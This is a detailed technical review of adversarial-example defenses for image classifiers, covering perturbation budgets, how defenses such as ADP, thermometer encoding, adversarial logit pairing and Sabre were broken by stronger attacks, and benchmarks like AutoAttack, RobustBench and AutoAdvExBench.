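An ordinary 8-bit image cannot store an L∞ change of 1/1020. If a pixel value is 120, the attacker can raise it to at most 120.25, and saving the image rounds it back to 120. Every other value rounds back too, so the saved image is identical to the original. Against an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file, both networks therefore keep their clean accuracy at this budget, and the plain ResNet50 is four points more accurate.

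Only someone who can feed fractional values to the network can use such a change. Researchers do this routinely because they hold the image in memory as decimal numbers. An ordinary image file can also produce fractional values in limited cases. If software shrinks a photograph by averaging blocks of four pixels and does not round the result, raising one pixel in a block by a full grey level raises the average by a quarter of a level.

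The rounding argument does not apply to the low L2 and L1 budgets, because an attacker can concentrate the change in fewer values. An L2 budget of 0.15 lets an attacker change more than 1,400 values by one grey level, and an L1 budget of 40 allows 10,200 such changes. An L∞ perturbation of 1/255 also survives being saved to a file, as in Carlini and Wagner's lowest-order-bit attack.

Dapello and colleagues had a good reason to use such low budgets in their study of neurons. They wanted to learn which ordinary networks were more robust than others, and chose low budgets to spread the results out. At four times those budgets, ordinary networks had almost no accuracy left, which made them hard to compare. The correlation with V1 was still 0.82 at the larger budgets, so it did not depend on the lowest budgets alone.

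A budget that suits comparing undefended networks may not suit ranking defenses, but Dapello and colleagues used the same six budgets for both.

### Against adversarial training

According to the abstract, VOneNets beat their base networks by 18% and the best existing methods by 3% on a benchmark that combines adversarial attacks with common image corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. The table shows where these gains come from. The adversarially trained network is a ResNet50 trained on L∞ changes of up to 4/255.

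| ResNet50 version | Clean | Attacks | Corruptions | Mean of attacks and corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% |

Nearly all of VOneNet's 18-point gain over the plain network comes from its results under attack, so it depends on the perturbation budgets Dapello and colleagues used. Corruptions contribute less than a point. VOneNet's 3-point lead over adversarial training comes from corruptions, where it was 7.7 points ahead, while under attack it was slightly behind.

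Even so, the second lead also depends on small budgets. The adversarially trained model was tested at L∞ budgets a sixteenth and a quarter of the one it was trained for, but training at the full budget had already lowered its clean accuracy. At a budget of zero, VOneNet is 9.3 points ahead simply because it classifies clean images better, so it must still be ahead at a budget just above zero.

VOneNet was probably more accurate than the adversarially trained network at the three low budgets, but less accurate by about four points or more at the three high ones. VOneNet's published averages were 63.8% at the low budgets and 38.3% at the high ones. The adversarially trained network could hardly exceed its clean accuracy of 62.4% at the low budgets, so to average 52.3% overall it needed at least 42.2% at the high ones.

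Dapello and colleagues extended the curves to four times the high budgets, where VOneNet fell nearly to chance. At those budgets, any network with more than about 8% accuracy under attack would make up for VOneNet's lead on corruptions. The adversarially trained network should do so easily in L∞, since it was trained for that budget, 4/255. The curves also showed VOneNet ahead over a considerable range of smaller budgets, most clearly in L1, which the other network was not trained on.

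The VOneNet paper acknowledges that adversarial training is still the strongest defense against the kind of attack used in training. It argues that VOneNet needs no compute-heavy training on attacked images and loses less accuracy elsewhere. This is a fair argument for readers who care about blur and noise as well as attacks, but the single average in the abstract supports it only if they also accept the six perturbation budgets.

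### Stated budgets and silent ones

Both groups disclosed their budgets. Pang and colleagues print an ε beside every PGD result, and Dapello and colleagues give their limits in all three norms and describe the lower ones as far too small to see. Because Pang and colleagues had published a budget of 0.01, Tramèr and colleagues could test the claim at exactly that size, and nobody could object that the attack's perturbations were too large.

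The omission of budgets from the abstracts is more serious for VOneNet than for ADP. Pang and colleagues claim only that their method "can improve adversarial robustness", without numbers. Dapello and colleagues give two percentages, and a reader who sees "18%" cannot know that half of the attacks behind it used changes averaging a quarter of a grey level or less. However, they tracked accuracy until it fell to zero, whereas Pang and colleagues tested two budgets per data set with PGD, leaving readers to guess the accuracy at others.

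Later descriptions of these defenses often repeated the robustness claim without the perturbation budget. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes ADP as a way to increase adversarial robustness, a year after Tramèr and colleagues had reduced ADP's accuracy to zero. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) credits VOneNet with "a remarkable improvement in adversarial robustness". Neither sentence states a budget, and adding one, such as "at ε = 0.01" or "up to 1/255", would have made both more informative.

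Researchers continued to develop both ideas. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) describes DVERGE's training objective in detail, and the 2024 survey describes an ensemble of several V1 models, each suited to a different type of attack or corruption. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) adapted VOneNet to Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of smaller images, and tested it on 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels.

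*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) also adapted the front end to Tiny ImageNet, but removed the noise generator. In the original experiments, VOneNet without its noise averaged about 20% accuracy under attack, only four points more than a plain ResNet50, so the 2020 results are weak evidence of how well this version would withstand an attack.

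## Breaks that kept the claimed budget: the ICLR 2018 defenses and adversarial logit pairing

Tramèr and colleagues attacked ADP at the budget its inventors had published. Two years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had done the same with nine defenses from ICLR 2018, attacking each within the threat model of its own paper. They admit that an attacker who ignores the threat model can often fool a classifier with changes nobody would see, but they kept to it because they wanted to prove that the original tests were inadequate and the claims false.

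### Nine defenses at their own budgets

The nine papers were those accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a proof. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong answer as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images and tried to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class, because confusing similar classes, such as German shepherd and Doberman, is only a minor error.

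The table gives their results. An asterisk marks defenses whose inventors also proposed adding adversarial training; the figures are for the defense alone.

| Defense | Data set | Norm | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding* | CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations* | ImageNet | L2 | 0.005 | 0% |
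| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding* | ImageNet | L∞ | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend* | CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2 | 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.015 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not refute the claims made for the last two.

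All seven broken defenses had what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the defense's own design. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an ordinary attack can't use it. The inventors designed a special attack for the encoded inputs and still measured 50% accuracy at 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they computed the network's answer, but replaced its steps with smooth ramps when they computed the gradient. Their attack with this approximate gradient cut accuracy to 1% at 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

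"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" claimed 80% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 with adversarial training added. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30% at the same budget, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without thermometer encoding.

Random resizing and padding obscures the gradient by randomizing the input. The defense scales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its inventors tested an attack designed for a small fixed set of these combinations and reported 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over new random draws at every step and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the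 classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

The attack used more computation than the defenders had expected, but its changes stayed within 0.031. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not limit the attacker's computing power, for instance to a few thousand steps. A defense that takes ten seconds to fool, they write, is no more robust than one that takes one second.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN replace the input with a similar image that a generative model considers likely. Differentiating through that long calculation produces gradients that vanish or explode. Attacking with approximate gradients reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%, but succeeded on only 45% of images against Defense-GAN.

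Some of the attacks needed less than the claimed budget. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. The input transformations, which include compressing an image or rebuilding it from patches of clean ones, failed completely at the smallest budget their inventors considered. These results also count against the defenses at every larger budget.

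### Why the rows do not rank the defenses

Defense-GAN has the highest figure in the table's last column, 55%, but that figure was measured on handwritten digits, a much easier task than CIFAR-10, and under a different norm.

The two forms of adversarial training share a data set and a norm, but cascade adversarial training was tested at a budget of 0.015, about half the one used for the model of Mądry and colleagues. At 0.015, their model keeps over 70% accuracy, while cascade adversarial training keeps 15% (16% in the paper's text). The gap at the same budget is therefore more than 50 points, compared with 32 in the table.

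Low accuracy under attack also doesn't mean that a defense's claim was broken. The cascade adversarial training paper had already reported a correspondingly low accuracy under a strong attack, so Athalye and colleagues had little to refute. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept twice as much accuracy at twice the budget, but this fell far short of the 80% its paper had claimed.

The two L2 budgets are hard to interpret. Athalye and colleagues describe their L2 figures as root-mean-square changes, averaged over the pixels instead of summed. For the input transformations, the table gives 0.005, a typical change of about one grey level, but the text gives 0.05, or about thirteen grey levels. The text also equates the figure with 0.01 in the measure used by the defense's inventors. If that measure divides the L2 norm of the change by the L2 norm of the image, 0.01 corresponds to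 about 0.005 for an image of medium brightness, so the table is probably right.

The 0.005 figure for Defense-GAN is stranger. As a root-mean-square change on an MNIST digit, it equals an L2 distance of 0.14, about an eighth of what Schott and colleagues needed to fool an undefended network on half the digits. Either Defense-GAN was much easier to fool than a network with no defense, or the 0.005 is measured on some other scale.

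Two groups of defenders commented privately on the attacks, and neither objected to the size of the perturbations. The inventors of the input transformations said their defense might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it rebuilt images from patches, an objection about the attacker's knowledge, which is a different part of the threat model. The inventors of the method based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how an image's neighbours are spread around it, said they had not meant it as a defense. Athalye and colleagues included it because the paper presented it as a detector that was hard to evade. They did not need to attack the detector, because it missed high-confidence adversarial images made to fool the classifier alone. Sharma and Chen found the same weakness in feature squeezing.

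### How adversarial logit pairing works

Athalye and colleagues had not broken adversarial training, but they noted that it was difficult to carry out on ImageNet. A month later, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) took up that problem in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*.

Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to each class before it converts them to probabilities. Adversarial training teaches the network to label an altered picture of a cat "cat", but gives it no sign that the altered picture is closer to that particular cat than to any other. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds this information by penalising differences between the two sets of scores. The network minimises

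J + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where J is the usual loss of adversarial training, z(x) is the list of logits for the clean image, z(x′) is the list for its attacked copy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the clean image scores 8 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, and the attacked copy scores 5, 4.5 and 0. Both get the right label, but the pairing term still adds 3² + 1.5², or 11.25, for the network to reduce.

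Kannan and colleagues tested ALP on ImageNet with L∞ changes of up to 16/255, twice the budget common today. Against changes of that size, an ordinary network had 0.7% accuracy. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images raised this to 3.9%, and adding the pairing term raised it to 27.9%. The abstract compares the 27.9% with an older model's 1.5%, but 3.9% is the better comparison because it isolates the effect of the pairing.

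Adversarial Logit Pairing called the L∞ limit a simplified task that suits benchmarks, and warned that its defenses were not yet sufficient to secure a real system. Its attacks took at most ten steps and were always targeted, meaning that they aimed at a particular wrong class. It used targeted attacks on the advice of Athalye and colleagues, who preferred them for ImageNet, but that advice was for attackers. Forcing a particular wrong class is harder than causing any error, which makes a successful attack more convincing but also makes the attack easier for a defense to survive.

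### The attack at 16/255

The official code for adversarial logit pairing (ALP) came out in July 2018, according to a later code repository, *evaluating logit pairing methods*. The same month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reported in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) that a released model had almost no robustness at the claimed budget.

They first used the evaluation code that came with the defense, and raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own standard PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and random target classes, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned the attacker's target class to 98.6%. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

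Engstrom and colleagues also ran the attack at budgets from 0 to 16/255, on both the ALP model and an ordinarily trained one, and plotted the success rate against ε. Including the undefended network was useful because a defense can fail at the claimed budget and still help at smaller ones. At 16/255 both networks had roughly 0% accuracy, which Engstrom and colleagues cite as an example of how ALP had not increased robustness. The example proves this only for the claimed budget, since the networks may still differ at a smaller one such as 2/255, which only the left-hand part of the plot can show.

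They explain the original result by saying that ALP slowed the attacker's search without removing the adversarial images. They plotted the loss around individual test images and found that ALP sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, with lower values close to the image. PGD still found adversarial images, but it typically needed more steps, and a ten-step attack would have stopped before reaching them.

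### The defenders' reply concerned the model

Kannan and colleagues privately acknowledged the result, but replied that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The objection was fair, because the 27.9% came from an Inception v3 network and Engstrom and colleagues had attacked a ResNet-50. *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the repository with their attack code, gives the ResNet-50's data set as ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. The attack matched the claim in norm, budget and type of target, but not in the model attacked. It broke the released model and made the published figure very doubtful without disproving it.

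The training differed too. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out that the attacked model was trained to classify only clean images, and that attacked images entered its training only through the pairing term. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested pairing with and without adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, using targeted attacks at the same budget of 16/255. The table compares a short PGD attack with a much stronger one, which took 400 larger steps and was restarted from 100 random points.

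| Model | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released ALP model, clean training | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Half clean, half attacked images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| The same with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacked images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| The same with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released model comes first under the short attack and last under the long one. The budget was the same in both columns.

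The pairing did seem to help in one version. Adding it to training on the half-and-half mixture raised accuracy under the strong attack by 4.1 points, far less than the 24 points Kannan and colleagues had reported on full ImageNet. Adding it to training on attacked images alone raised that accuracy by 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 images tested, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues are unsure whether even the larger gain is real, since a stronger attack might remove it.

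Two other methods from the same paper did worse. They take less computation to train because they need no attacked images. Clean logit pairing pulls together the scores of random pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing keeps all the scores small. On MNIST, at the usual budget of 0.3, they appeared to give 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy under PGD with its default settings. With more and larger steps and 10,000 random starts, PGD reduced these to 4.1% and 5.0%. An adversarially trained network kept 88.0% under the same attack.

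### What became of the 27.9%

In December 2018, five months after the attack, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) still gave 27.9% as the best earlier result on ImageNet and compared its own defense with it. Xie, Wu and colleagues added blocks to their networks that smooth the internal signals, where adversarial changes show up as noise, and trained the networks only on attacked images. They reported 55.7% under the same protocol as Kannan and colleagues (targeted PGD, ten steps, 16/255).

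Unlike the ALP paper, they also kept the attack running, and after 2,000 steps accuracy was 42.6%. That is 13 points lower than after ten steps, so the ten-step test overstated this defense's robustness too, though the defense kept most of its accuracy. The attacks were still targeted, and accuracy would probably be lower against an attacker who accepts any wrong answer.

Another result from Xie and colleagues undermines the ALP paper's comparison. Their ResNet-101 without smoothing blocks, trained only on attacked images, reached 49.7% accuracy under the ten-step attack, whereas Kannan and colleagues had measured 3.9% for adversarial training without pairing. The networks and training differed in several ways, including the number of attack steps during training (30 for Xie and colleagues), so the two figures do not isolate a cause. But they suggest that the baseline was low because of how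 Kannan and colleagues carried out adversarial training, and that adversarial training could work on ImageNet without logit pairing.

Later work still used the pairing term. *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020) calls ALP the "most classic" adversarial training method of its kind and sets out to improve it. It uses PGD at 0.3 on MNIST, 12 grey levels on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 8 on CIFAR, with at most ten steps on SVHN and CIFAR. That is a short attack to use on a successor to ALP, which longer attacks had broken two years earlier.

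### What a matched budget leaves open

Keeping to the claimed budget rules out complaints about the size of the changes, but it favors defenses that claim less. Athalye and colleagues list cascade adversarial training, with 15% accuracy at 0.015, among the defenses they did not break. Its accuracy at 0.031 can be no higher than 15%, and may well be lower than the 9% they report at that budget for PixelDefend, which they count as broken. The two defenses are classified differently because their inventors made different claims, and the table provides no evidence that cascade adversarial training resists attacks any better than PixelDefend.

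Athalye and colleagues ask for realistic threat models, but their conditions concern what the attacker knows and how much computation is allowed. They set no minimum for ε, so a defender could still limit a robustness claim to changes of a single grey level.

They also look beyond the claimed budget when judging how useful a defense is. In discussing adversarial training, they cite Sharma and Chen's L1 attack as evidence that training on L∞ perturbations gives only limited robustness in other norms. They present this as a limitation without disputing the L∞ claim, which seems the right way to use a result from outside the threat model.

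### Budgets when a program does the attacking

Reading nine papers to find nine threat models is manageable, but it becomes a burden when the attacks are automatic and there are dozens of defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether large language models can break defenses unaided. It contains 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The defenses include feature squeezing, MagNet, thermometer encoding and adversarial logit pairing.

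The model gets the defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered copies that fool the classifier. The benchmark fixes one L∞ budget per data set: 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 for MNIST. Carlini and colleagues justify these as standard values from the literature. A script can then check the size of every change and count the classifier's errors without anyone having to interpret a paper.

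The drawback is that the benchmark's budget may differ from a defense's claimed budget. The difference is harmless for adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet, because its claimed budget was 16/255 and any change within 8/255 is also within that limit. For a defense with a claimed budget of only 0.015, a success at 8/255 (about 0.031) would refute the claim only if the changes happened to stay within 0.015. Feature squeezing never had a stated budget, so the benchmark supplies one. If a defense's claimed budget is in L2, an L∞ limit of 8/255 may allow changes that exceed it.

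The threshold for success has a similar effect. An attack succeeds if it brings accuracy below half of the classifier's accuracy on clean images. Suppose a defense with 85% clean accuracy reports 40% at 8/255. An attack that lowers its accuracy to 41% counts as a success, though the claim still holds. If another defense with the same clean accuracy claims 80%, an attack that lowers its accuracy to 45% counts as a failure, though it shows that the claim is badly wrong.

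Carlini and colleagues warn that no successful attack in the benchmark is a definitive break, because they may have run some defenses in simplified form or with poor settings. The difference in budgets is another reason for this caution.

Failed attacks need at least as much scrutiny as successful ones. In the March 2025 results, the most successful model broke 11 of the 51 real implementations. No model broke any of the 16 that used an early version of the TensorFlow programming library, mostly because the models kept calling functions which that version does not have. Those 16 defenses kept their accuracy, but this is not evidence that they are robust at any budget.

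One budget per data set is a sensible choice for measuring attackers' skill, because every model is given the same task. To judge the defenses as well, the benchmark could store each paper's norm, ε and claimed accuracy next to its code, and have the script test the returned images against those numbers too. The standard budget would then be needed only for papers that never stated one.

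## Sabre: what a defense's own accuracy figures revealed

The published curve for the ensemble built on error-correcting codes still showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget where no classifier can do much better than 10%. Four years later, *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) presented a similar curve at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The paper claimed three times the robustness of the best earlier defense.

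Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke Sabre by changing one line of its evaluation code. In a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), he argued that the attack should have been unnecessary because some of the accuracy figures in the Sabre paper were mathematically impossible.

### What Sabre does to an image

Sabre cleans an image in two stages before it is classified. The paper's full title names them as "Adaptive Spectral Filtering and Input Reconstruction". Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall light and dark to fine ones that carry edges and grain. The strengths of these patterns make up the image's spectrum. A spectral filter weakens or removes some of the patterns, and an adaptive filter selects which ones to suit the input. A neural network then rebuilds the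 image from what is left, and an ordinary classifier labels the rebuilt version.

Sabre has much the same aim as feature squeezing. Diallo and Patras proposed Sabre for images and other kinds of data, and claimed that it withstands an attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters.

The threefold improvement is hard to interpret without a data set, a norm and a budget. It cannot refer to accuracy under attack on MNIST at the usual budget of 0.3, because the Madry model already reaches about 88% there, and three times that would exceed 100%.

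### Accuracy at a budget that erases the digit

The figure that Carlini criticises most plots accuracy on MNIST against the L∞ budget for Sabre, for an adversarially trained network and for an undefended one. In the post, he writes that Sabre's accuracy is over 60% at ε = 0.5. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* gives about 92.66%, which the language model GPT-4 read off the plot and he says he checked. The argument works with either number.

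At a perturbation budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so Carlini puts the highest possible accuracy at 10%. The exact limit on the MNIST test set is 11.35%, the share of images that show a one. The attack in the Sabre paper therefore missed a harmful change for at least 48 of every 100 digits if accuracy was 60%, and for at least 81 if it was 92.66%. The 60% figure may be correct for the one attack used, but it cannot be Sabre's robust accuracy, however the defense works.

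The grey-square proof works only because Diallo and Patras's plot extends to 0.5. Rounding protects purely black or white pixels against any change smaller than 0.5, so a classifier could in principle keep nearly all its accuracy up to 0.49. However, the accuracy of Binary ABS, which rounds its inputs, was down to 50% by 0.44. An accuracy of 92% at 0.45 would therefore be good reason for suspicion, but it would not prove an error.

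### More accurate under attack than without one

In another of the paper's results, Sabre has 83% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 94% on attacked ones. An attacker can submit any input unchanged, including the 17 in every 100 that the classifier already gets wrong, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 83%. To produce the 94% figure, the attack must have corrected the classifier's mistakes on at least 11 of every 100 inputs.

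Diallo and Patras replied that the defense removes noise from its inputs, which had raised its accuracy. Carlini answered that an attack that leaves the input unchanged would then be stronger than the ones Diallo and Patras had used. This seems right. Noise removal might explain why the attack did little harm, but a competent attacker would not submit an altered image that the classifier labels correctly when the original would have fooled it.

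This evidence is a little weaker than the grey-square argument because it assumes that the same classifier produced both numbers. In the code that Carlini reprints, Sabre takes ε as a setting. If that setting differed between the clean and attacked tests, the two figures belong to two versions of the defense, and the second might be more accurate. The same doubt would apply to a curve that rises with the budget, but not to the result at ε = 0.5, where the limit of 11.35% holds for each version separately.

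### A perturbation of 2.5 on a scale of 1

The same conference had accepted another defense with impossible results a year earlier. Carlini reproduces a plot from that paper in which attackers succeed only about 30% of the time when they may change each MNIST pixel by up to 2.5, though pixel values range only from 0 to 1. A budget of 1.0 lets an attacker replace any digit with any other picture, so the success rate at 1.0 or above must be 100% unless the classifier gives the same answer to every input.

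A mix-up between raw and normalised pixels would not make the result possible. The standard deviation for MNIST is about 0.31, so 2.5 in normalised units would be about 0.77 on the raw scale, which is still more than 0.5. The result would be possible if 2.5 meant grey levels out of 255, but Carlini says explicitly that the maximum was 1.

The 2023 paper also claimed that its defense resists an attacker who may overwrite the central 90% of the image. Nearly every MNIST digit lies entirely within that area, so the attacker could erase a seven and draw a three. As with the grey square, a reader can see that a successful attack exists without knowing how the defense works.

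### One line of evaluation code

To find the gradient for Sabre, PGD has to calculate backwards through the classifier, then the reconstruction and the filter. The evaluation code that Diallo and Patras released replaced the last part with an approximation.

Athalye and colleagues had used the same technique, called BPDA ("backward pass differentiable approximation"), against thermometer encoding and PixelDefend. Its most common version computes the gradient as if the operation had returned the image unchanged.

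BPDA is useful when an operation has no usable gradient. Sabre's cleaning stages did have one, and replacing it deprived the attack of information about which wave patterns the filter kept. As a result, the attack probably used much of its perturbation budget on patterns that the filter then removed.

Carlini deleted the wrapper that applied BPDA, and accuracy fell to 0%. This changed one line of the defenders' code and left their perturbation budget in place, so nobody could object to the size of his perturbations. The fault was also an unusual form of gradient masking. In most of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke, the design of the defense obstructed the gradients. Sabre's obstacle was in the test code, so an attacker who wrote their own code would never have encountered it.

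### The later versions

Diallo and Patras responded that their first code release had been incomplete, and published a new one. It contained a rounding step that Carlini could not find in the paper. Rounding has almost no usable gradient, so BPDA was appropriate this time, but the evaluation did not use it. Carlini wrapped the rounding step in BPDA, again a one-line change, and reports that this broke the defense.

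The break was less complete than the first. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, the attack succeeded on only 21% of MNIST images. The rounding step in the reprinted code may explain why. It rounds to whole numbers when the budget ε is 0.08 or more, and to one decimal place when ε is smaller. If the step acts on pixels between 0 and 1, it turns every MNIST pixel black or white at the usual budget of 0.3. Converting images to black and white in this way gave even the ordinary network of Schott and colleagues real protection.

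Rounding should help much less on CIFAR-10. At 8/255 the code would round each value to the nearest tenth, leaving eleven possible values about 25 grey levels apart. An attacker allowed to change a value by 8 grey levels can push it across a rounding cutoff if it starts within 8 grey levels of one. If the values are spread evenly, about 63% of them are close enough, and when one crosses a cutoff, rounding turns a change of at most 8 grey levels into one of about 25.

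Carlini sent the second attack to the defenders about six weeks before he published his post on 6 May. They told him that the rounding fix was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10, but they had not supplied or described the adjustment when the post appeared. In late May they provided new code, which he says contained about 300 lines of changes that the paper does not document. He broke this version by disabling one line. The final version of his paper, dated 1 July 2024, includes a fourth break, which reduced accuracy to 4%.

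### The defenders' position and the conference

Carlini is the source for most of what the defenders said in reply. By his account, Diallo and Patras said that the added components were not fundamental to their method and were left out of the paper because conference papers have limited space. He objected that these statements are inconsistent, because if the defense is secure without the components, they were not needed to stop his attack, and if it needs them, the paper should have described them.

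The defenders' point about space is reasonable, and Carlini acknowledges that released code can contain mistakes, especially after someone has cleaned it up for publication. But the first released version had 0% accuracy once the test was corrected, so whatever was missing from it was essential to the result. A missing component also couldn't explain the published MNIST curve, because the limit at 0.5 applies to every classifier.

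Carlini wrote to the defenders six times and then asked the conference's program chairs to help him get the missing details. Several exchanges with the chairs produced nothing new. According to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Agenda* (2024), the conference ran from 20 to 23 May. This was two weeks after Carlini's post and a few days before the defenders sent the third version of the code. Diallo presented the work there. The dblp bibliography lists *Sabre* on pages 2901 to 2919 of the proceedings, with no note of a withdrawal or correction.

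Carlini blames the review process more than the defenders. He had written papers on how to evaluate defenses, including one meant to help reviewers. He thinks anyone who knew the grey-square argument would have rejected both the 2023 and the 2024 paper, though he acknowledges that reviewers are unpaid and may have been overworked. His criticism is fair at least for the MNIST figure, which a reviewer could have checked without running any code.

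### How much an impossible point proves

A reviewer who noticed Sabre's accuracy at 0.5 would have known that the attack had failed at that budget, but not what Sabre's true accuracy was at 0.3. A very weak attack on the Madry model could also produce an impossible figure at 0.5, such as 90% accuracy, even though that model really is robust at 0.3. An impossible figure is therefore a reason to reject the evaluation and ask for a better one, which is needed to show whether the defense works.

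It does lower confidence in the rest of the curve, because evaluators usually run the same attack at every budget. An attack that cannot find a harmful change at 0.5, where one is certain to exist, may well miss others at 0.3. Stronger attacks reduced accuracy to 5% or less for both Sabre and the ensemble with error-correcting codes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often that happens, especially because researchers tend to attack defenses that already look suspicious.

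Accuracy that falls as expected when the budget grows is only weak evidence that an evaluation is sound. ADP's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by 18 points between budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that its true accuracy had already reached zero at 0.01. Even a weak attack can produce such a decline, because it does more damage when it may make larger changes.

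## Is 8/255 the right budget for a benchmark?

The grey-square argument rules out an L∞ budget of 0.5 on any data set, but it does not show which smaller budget to use. For CIFAR-10, most researchers settled on 8/255, about a sixteenth as large. The best-known public ranking of defenses depends on this budget, which critics have called both too large and too narrow.

### Where the number came from

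In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with ε set to 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, attacking each training image with seven PGD steps of size 2. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. Beyond their general aim of capturing visual similarity, they gave no reason for choosing 8 over, say, 4 or 12.

They also invited other researchers to attack the CIFAR-10 network, as they had for MNIST. This invitation probably helped spread the budget. By 2018, Athalye and colleagues were attacking most of their CIFAR-10 defenses at 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded down. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a rigorous justification of budgets near 0.03 and found none. They suspect the choice was "purely empirical".

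### How AutoAttack and RobustBench fixed it

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to make evaluations of defenses independent of the attacker's skill. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

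Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and halve the step when progress stalls. One version increases the usual training loss. The other uses a ratio of gaps between the network's raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves this ratio and every label unchanged, but it can make the gradients of the usual loss so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, and the fourth, the Square Attack, is a random search.

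Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Accuracy under the attack was lower than the defenders had reported for all but one network, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 points. They did not adapt the attack to any of these networks, yet it reduced ADP's accuracy to zero.

AutoAttack users choose only the norm and ε, so a public ranking also needed an agreed budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the budgets for their *RobustBench* leaderboards at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. They used thresholds "established in the literature", which they say are chosen so that no permitted change should alter an image's true label.

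Liang and colleagues object that the same reason would support other values. They are right, because if no change of 8 grey levels alters a label, no change of 4 does either. The reason justifies an upper limit on the budget, but not the choice of any particular value below that limit.

A fixed budget does make scores from different years comparable. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.0% accuracy. The leading RobustBench entry in 2021 kept 66.56%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported 73.71%, then a record, after training a very large network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic.

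### Why 0.031 has its own group

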